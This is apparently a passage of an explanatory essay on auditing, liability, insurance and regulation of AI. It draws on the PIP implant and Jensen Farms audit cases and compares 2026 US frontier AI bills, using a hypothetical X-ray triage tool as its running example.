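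French courts took a different view of the facts. In January 2017 a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of 20,000 women, a total of €60 million. On appeal, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) found that TÜV and its French subcontractor should have noticed that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. In 2004 PIP bought no approved gel but made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. PIP had concealed its purchases of industrial gel but had not falsified its records of the approved gel.

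France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), upheld the finding of fault because the mismatch was an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit, which would have uncovered the fraud. But it sent part of the case to Lyon because the lower court had held TÜV liable for implants from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors could not have spotted the mismatch before November 2004. In a separate case that started in 2011, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) had held TÜV liable only for the period from September 2006, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two more French rulings, both from 2024, that certifiers can be liable for failing to make surprise visits.

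The French and German courts applied the same EU rule but disagreed about whether TÜV had reason to be suspicious. TÜV argued that it had no duty to go through PIP's accounts without prior suspicion. The French view is persuasive because TÜV's auditors said that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in their audits. Since they chose to look at the purchases, they should have noticed that the main ingredient was missing.

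An AI auditor could face a similar mismatch. Suppose the X-ray developer's records describe a test on 149 urgent cases drawn at random, but its invoices show that it obtained only 5,000 X-rays, of which about 50 would be urgent. An auditor who saw both documents and asked no questions would be in much the same position as TÜV in France.

### Cantaloupes with a score of 96%

On 25 July 2011, auditor James Dilorio inspected the packing house at Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in Colorado. He worked for Bio Food Safety, a subcontractor of the auditing firm PrimusLabs. He gave the farm 96% and a "superior" rating, days before the first person fell ill (Marler, *The Deadly 2011 Cantaloupe Listeria Outbreak*). The farm's melons carried listeria, a bacterium that can cause fatal infections. At least 147 people became ill and 33 died.

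The auditor had recorded some of the problems. He noted that the farm washed its melons in water without any antimicrobial solution, which it had used the year before, when the president of Bio Food Safety gave it a score of 95%. He also deducted ten points because the handwashing stations had no hot water. Food Safety News' *The Primus Audit and its Failures and Victims’ Allegation* (2014) sets out the victims' argument that such basic faults should have made the farm fail automatically.

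Their complaint applies to any audit that adds up points. An X-ray tool that met 24 of 25 equally weighted requirements would also score 96%, even if the one it failed was the limit on missed cases. Marler, who represented victims, expected auditors to reply that they only do the kind of audit the client orders. This is a fair point about scope, but less convincing when the result is a single word like "superior", which a shop can repeat without saying what the audit covered.

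Both the client and the victims sued PrimusLabs. According to van Laack (2013), in *Jensen Farms Sues Auditor PrimusLabs*, the farm's owners, Eric and Ryan Jensen, claimed that the firm had presented itself as an expert in food safety and that its subcontractor had given them bad advice. The victims, unlike the Jensens, had not paid PrimusLabs for advice and had probably never heard of it, so they had to show that it owed a duty to people who ate the melons.

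The judge let the victims' claims go ahead. Barfblog's *Go to grocery, plenty of abuse* reports that he accepted that PrimusLabs knew or should have known the melons were being held until its audit. He also allowed claims by the distributor and a supermarket chain. Perishable News' *PrimusLabs Dismissed From Jensen Farms Litigation* (2015) reports that PrimusLabs settled all the civil cases before trial, so no court decided whether the audit was negligent. The Jensen brothers pleaded guilty to criminal charges and received probation, including six months of home detention.

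### What an AI auditor would answer for

An auditor who certifies the X-ray developer's management system vouches for how the company runs its business to anyone who might buy from it. A hospital that lost money would struggle to recover it from the auditor, because the certificate is meant for so many potential buyers and states no miss rate that the hospital could have relied on. An injured patient would have a better chance, but would probably need to prove that the auditor overlooked a clear warning, as in the French cases.

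An audit of whether the developer kept its own rules supports a narrower claim. An auditor who truthfully reports that the developer followed weak rules has made no false statement. A judge quoted in the California Court of Appeal's *Leining v. Foster Poultry Farms, Inc.* (2021) noted that the plaintiff could cite no case in which a producer had met outside standards and still lost because the standards were lax. The auditor's risk is missing a breach. If the auditor overlooked a six-month backlog in the developer's reviews of reported misses, patients harmed by the same fault in the meantime could argue that a careful audit would have prevented the harm.

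A tester who reports that version 3 misses at most 2% of urgent cases faces the greatest risk of liability, because the claim is specific, it is written for the hospital, and the hospital's records may later prove it wrong. The test on 236 urgent cases might earn the tester €100,000. Suppose the tester carelessly lets the developer choose the X-rays and passes a tool that misses 5%. At one hospital, the tool would seriously harm 15 more patients a year than the requirement allows. At €150,000 per patient, their losses would total €2.25 million, more than 22 times the fee.

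The law can therefore penalize auditors for doing the most useful kind of audit. A cautious firm might refuse to state a miss rate and instead offer to confirm that the developer "follows good testing practice", which tells the hospital less but exposes the firm to fewer claims. Cardozo's fear of unlimited liability deserves some weight, but it applies less to a test of one version at one hospital, where the people at risk and the size of the likely losses are easy to estimate in advance.

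Auditors will also try to limit their liability by contract. If the hospital hired the tester and agreed to cap damages at the fee, it might recover only €100,000 of its own losses. The patients signed nothing, so the cap would not normally bind them. Hearst promised only a refund or a replacement under its seal, and Ault held that this did not limit what an injured buyer could claim. English law goes further by barring businesses from excluding or restricting liability for death or injury caused by their negligence.

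A notice restricting a report to the developer's use protects the auditor better against outsiders who lose money, because it makes their reliance on the report harder to justify. The auditor can also have the developer promise to reimburse it for any claims, but that promise is worthless if the developer goes bankrupt, as PIP did.

### How insurers price a tool they can't see into

Insurers combine risk management and assurance. They estimate the expected loss to set a price, and they ask for tests or certificates to decide whom to cover and on what terms.

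Suppose 100 developers each sell a triage tool to one hospital. Ninety of the tools would each cost an insurer €375,000 a year in claims, and the other ten, which miss ten times as many urgent cases, would each cost €3.75 million. An insurer that couldn't tell them apart would have to charge each developer at least €712,500 a year. Many of the better developers would go without insurance at that price, and the insurer would have to raise the price for those who stayed.

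Requiring each tool to pass the 149-case test would keep out nearly all the worse ones. The insurer could then limit the policy to the tested version and require a new test after each update.

An insurer has a stronger reason than most auditors to want an accurate result, since it pays if the result is wrong. But it pays only for injuries that lead to successful claims. If only four in ten harmed patients discovered that an AI tool was involved, the expected cost of claims would be 60% lower than if all of them did, even though just as many patients were harmed.

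The terms of a policy can also leave patients without cover. Allianz insured PIP only for harm in French territory. Neumann, in *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz*, explains that the EU's top court found in 2020 that this limit was not unlawful discrimination by nationality. A woman who received PIP implants in Germany therefore couldn't use that argument to claim from Allianz.

AI creates a further difficulty for insurers because many of their customers may use the same model. If an insurer covers 1,000 companies that each have a 1% chance a year of causing a €1 million loss, its expected payout is €10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay close to that in most years. If all the companies depend on one model and fail together, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other.

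### Exclusions and AI cover

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability coverage. The broadest version excludes claims for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. An X-ray tool that only ranks images probably wouldn't count as generative, but one that drafts the radiologist's report would.

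The American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much wider exclusion, for almost any use or development of AI. It wrote the clause for several types of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which professionals buy to cover claims of careless work. An audit firm whose policy contained this exclusion could be uninsured against claims over its testing of the X-ray tool.

Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. A developer can guarantee, for example, that its tool misses at most 2% of urgent cases, and the insurance helps pay what the developer owes customers if the tool does worse. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering liability cover for AI failures through underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Armilla assesses the model before offering cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American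 start-up that launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1.

These products give developers a commercial reason to state a requirement and have someone test it. Only some types of cover also help the patient. A performance guarantee would compensate the hospital for buying a tool that missed 3% of urgent cases instead of 2%, but the five additional patients who came to serious harm would still need a liability claim against a defendant able to pay it.

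## How regulators can choose between process and outcome duties

A regulator can act before anyone suffers a loss, whereas lawsuits and insurance claims come afterward. But it has to decide what to demand. It could tell the X-ray developer which methods to use, limit how many urgent cases the tool may miss, or order the developer to study its own risks and plan how to control them.

### Means, results or management

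*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares three kinds of rule. A technology-based rule prescribes the means, for example that two radiologists must label every X-ray used in training. A performance-based rule prescribes a result that assurance providers can test for, such as a miss rate of at most 2%, and leaves the means to the developer. A management-based rule makes risk management a legal duty by requiring the developer to identify hazards, plan how to control them and check that the plan works.

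A performance-based rule works if the regulator can measure the result, or something closely related to it, at a reasonable cost. A technology-based rule works if firms operate in much the same way and their methods stay stable for years, because one method then suits them all. If firms differ and the result is hard to measure, neither rule works well. Coglianese and Lazer find the case for requiring firms to plan strongest in this situation.

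Their main example is food safety. American meat inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but plants sometimes have to ship meat before the results arrive. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore ordered meat and poultry plants to find the points where contamination could occur, set a limit for each, monitor it and keep records. The department also set limits for salmonella as a second safeguard. A federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that the department had no power to set these limits, because they partly measured contamination already on the raw meat when it arrived at the plant. A limit on missed X-rays could raise a similar problem if the hospital's own software lost some of the images.

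Coglianese and Lazer also worked out when a firm needs an order to plan. A firm will study its risks voluntarily only if

E(M) > C

where C is the cost of the study and E(M) is the payoff the firm expects from acting on it. Once the firm has the results, it will act on them voluntarily only if the actual payoff, M, is positive.

Suppose a study costs the X-ray developer €50,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a change that saves it €1 million. The expected payoff is €100,000, more than the study costs, so the developer pays for it. Now suppose the law requires developers to make every safety improvement their studies find, and the study also has a 10% chance of finding one that costs €2 million. The expected payoff falls to minus €100,000, and the developer does better by skipping the study. A regulator that wants expensive improvements therefore usually has to require developers both to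 run the study and to make the improvements it finds.

Massachusetts required factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of the factories reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had planned. But regulators can't expect a planning requirement to produce improvements that cost the firm more than they save.

### The case for a leash

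Most AI regulation in the West has been management-based so far, according to *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Coglianese and Crum think this is the right approach in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). AI systems differ in their design, data and uses, and they keep changing, so no regulator could write fixed rules to suit them all. For example, a ban on using race as a variable wouldn't prevent discrimination, because a model can learn to use postcodes to discriminate. The ban could even stop a developer from checking its model for bias.

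Coglianese and Crum compare management duties to a dog's leash, which lets the dog explore but works only if someone holds the other end. Under these duties, firms would have to document what a system is for and how it could cause harm, test it, monitor it, and let regulators or auditors examine the records. In support, they cite studies that found lower levels of toxic air pollution in states with planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food safety plans became compulsory.

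Coglianese and Lazer report that regulators had trouble enforcing the food rules. Three years after the rule for fish processors took effect, most processors' plans still didn't comply. Inspectors visited once a year, and about half the time the product line they had chosen wasn't running, so they only read the paperwork. Meat plants had inspectors on site continuously, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. Officials in two large offices said reviewing all the plans could take up to five more years.

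Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that firms may "go through the motions", and want audits to prevent this. They also accept performance tests for AI with a narrow purpose. An AI-assisted car brake, for instance, should pass the same test as any other brake. By that reasoning, the X-ray tool should also have to pass a test, so their argument against fixed limits applies mainly to general-purpose models.

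### What risk regulation leaves out

Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, criticises the wider turn to risk regulation, which includes management duties, partly because it works best for harms people can count. It is easier to record ten seriously harmed patients in a risk register than the humiliation of a job applicant whom a tool wrongly rejected. Numbers can also make a policy decision, such as how many harmed patients are too many, look like a technical one.

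Some harms can't be counted, which is a stronger objection to numerical limits than to management duties. A regulator can still order a company to consider such harms, as the EU's draft standard does with fundamental rights, but an auditor may then be able to check little more than whether the company considered them.

Kaminski also objects that regulators who focus on risk usually assume people will use the technology, and try to fix it without first asking whether people should use it at all. The X-ray developer's risk file will contain ways to reduce missed cases, but it is unlikely to cover whether the hospital should hire another radiologist instead. Lawmakers can answer this objection by adding other kinds of rule. The AI Act bans some uses, and a licensing system lets a regulator refuse permission. Kaminski herself suggests conditional licences, liability and rules about design.

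Her third objection is that risk regulation usually doesn't compensate injured people. If the X-ray developer neglects its risk file, the state may collect a fine, but the patient gets nothing. The regulator also misses what lawsuits would have revealed about the harm.

Liability also has gaps, as Kaminski acknowledges in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*. AI can harm many people at once, the cause is often hard to prove, and some of the harm may not have happened yet. This seems a good reason to have both liability and risk management. Her objection is strongest against laws that grant immunity in exchange for risk management, as the first version of California's SB 813 nearly did.

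### An X-ray tool, a hiring system and a frontier model

For the X-ray tool, a public limit on the miss rate is better than a prescribed method. A regulator can measure the result that matters most, and a test costs little compared with the harm a bad tool can cause at a single hospital. Developers also use different methods and change them often.

The developer still needs some process duties. Coglianese and Crum warn that a model might learn to recognise abnormal chest X-rays from timestamps on the images. Such a tool could pass the test at one hospital, then start failing when the hospital changed its image software. A duty to investigate what the model relies on, and to monitor it after the sale, would help catch this problem.

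A regulator can measure only part of the result of a hiring system. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 40 of each would do it well. A tool selects those 40 men. It also selects 40 women, but only 20 of them would do the job well. Because it has selected 40% of each group, the impact ratio that New York City makes employers publish is a perfect 1. Yet the tool has rejected half of the women who would do the job well and none of the men who would. The regulator can't see this, because rejected applicants never do the job.

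A minimum impact ratio would still catch crude bias, like that of the experimental hiring tool Amazon abandoned, which had learned from past applications to favour men. Beyond that, a regulator has to rely on process duties, such as requiring the employer to show why the tool's criteria predict good work. Rejected applicants also need to know that the employer used a tool and have some way to challenge the decision.

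For a frontier model, the outcome to prevent is a catastrophe, which should be so rare that regulators cannot measure the risk by counting cases. To show with 95% confidence that a model has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, a regulator would need 2,995 years of use without one. Five developers with one model each would take about 600 years to accumulate that much use, even if the models never changed.

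The regulator therefore has to rely on management duties and indirect measures, such as tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. It can prescribe specific methods for some parts of the problem, such as protecting a model from theft. Frontier developers are also few enough for a regulator to examine each one closely, which the government never managed to do with fish processors.

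### The proposals in Congress

The main federal proposals cover frontier developers, so they would not affect the X-ray developer or most employers. In June 2026 Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to a story republished by ArcaMax, it would have required developers with revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and undergo audits by licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the audits would have happened twice a year.

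The draft would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and it drew opposition from House Democrats within hours. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless lawmakers changed its treatment of state laws. Such a freeze is especially harmful when nobody knows which kind of rule works, because it stops states from trying alternatives.

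In July Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains that large developers would have to follow their published frameworks, which would have to meet federal minimum requirements. An independent auditor would check compliance once a year. The developer would publish a redacted report, which would also go to the Commerce Department, the US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who opted in. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, reads the bill as overriding new state laws only on certain subjects, including outside audits and incident reports.

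The definition of catastrophic risk also changed between the June draft and the July text. The draft didn't require the harm to come from a single incident, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts only harm from a single incident, and its definition is much the same as the one in the Illinois law. If a model helped 100 people commit one murder each, the deaths could have counted under the draft but not under the July text.

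Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, and it now has two rivals. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Maloy is a Republican, which makes the draft the only bipartisan proposal of the three. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place:

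| Proposal | What the developer must show | Who evaluates the model | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Evaluation results, with no binding federal safety standard | IVOs | The government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | That an advanced model deserves approval | IVOs | The developer can't release the model |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | That a model meets government safety standards, before the company uses it internally or releases it | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary can block release |

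The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which partly answers Kaminski's objection about compensation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on an earlier blueprint, argued that liability for severe harm would give a developer's other duties consequences, but that someone still had to turn the principle into a workable standard.

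The draft would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's AI capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months, and a model could be several generations out of date by then.

None of the three was law on 4 December 2026. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

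### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act differ mainly in who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A developer that needs approval has to wait until it can show that the model is acceptable. If the government can only block a model, the developer can go ahead until officials find enough evidence to stop it. With evidence as unclear as METR's on the speed-up at Anthropic, a company would probably have to wait under the first rule but could go ahead under the second.

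Making developers wait can harm people. A good triage tool can fail a small test by bad luck. Suppose the new tool misses 1% of urgent cases and the hospital's older tool misses 5%. If the hospital keeps using the older tool while the developer arranges a bigger test, 20 more patients a year come to serious harm. Delaying a frontier model can also keep people from something useful, but the argument for waiting is much stronger than for most products because a catastrophe might be impossible to reverse.

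Approval also depends on the agency's capacity to review models. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that the force of a release requirement would be limited by the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. If an agency can properly examine five models a year and developers submit 20, it has to delay 15 or approve some without examining them properly.

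In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, modeled a proposal on aviation. In the United States, a manufacturer must show that a new airliner's design meets published safety standards, and the aviation regulator must certify the design before airlines can carry passengers in it.

One objection is that frontier AI has no comparable standards. Aircraft engineers can draw on decades of accident investigations and calculate how often many parts will fail, but nobody can calculate how often a frontier model will help cause a catastrophe. An airliner also has a known use, and its design changes slowly. Even so, aircraft certification can go wrong, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX, for which the regulator had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees.

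The United States began certifying aircraft in the 1920s, long before it had good standards, and improved them as investigators learned from crashes. That is a fair argument for starting early with AI, but nobody should plan to learn about catastrophic AI risk from disasters. The regulator would have to learn from near misses instead, so developers would have to report them.

A draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers became public in October. It would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous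 model legally harder than it is now.

### Combining the duties

A regulator that doesn't know where to set a limit can start with process duties and use them to find out. It could require every developer of triage tools to measure missed cases the same way for two years. If half of the tools missed 1% or less, the regulator could easily defend a limit of 2%.

If developers know that their reported results will determine the future limit, however, they have a reason to make their tools look worse than they are, so independent testers should do the measuring. The law should also give the regulator a deadline to set the limit or explain why it can't, because otherwise the temporary process duties could become permanent.

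Private testers can check compliance with limits that already exist. *Regulatory Markets* proposes that governments set the goals and require companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, called for a similar system in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

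Coglianese and Lazer point out that private certifiers have a reason to be lenient with their clients. The regulator must then determine both whether the company broke the rules and whether the certifier should have noticed. Repeat measurements like those in Gujarat make this easier, but they need a fixed limit and a standard way to measure compliance. Without a public limit, verifiers can also compete for clients by requiring less of them. This is a weakness of the revised FRONTIER Act, which relies on IVOs but has no binding federal safety standard for them to apply.

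The number of companies matters as well. If 100 developers make triage tools, it makes sense to license private testers and recheck some of their work. For the frontier developers, of which there are about five, the Institute for Security and Technology suggested that government assessments could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. The SAFE AI Act relies on government assessments, but the government would have to recruit evaluators from a small group of experts whom the same companies also want to hire, usually for much more money.
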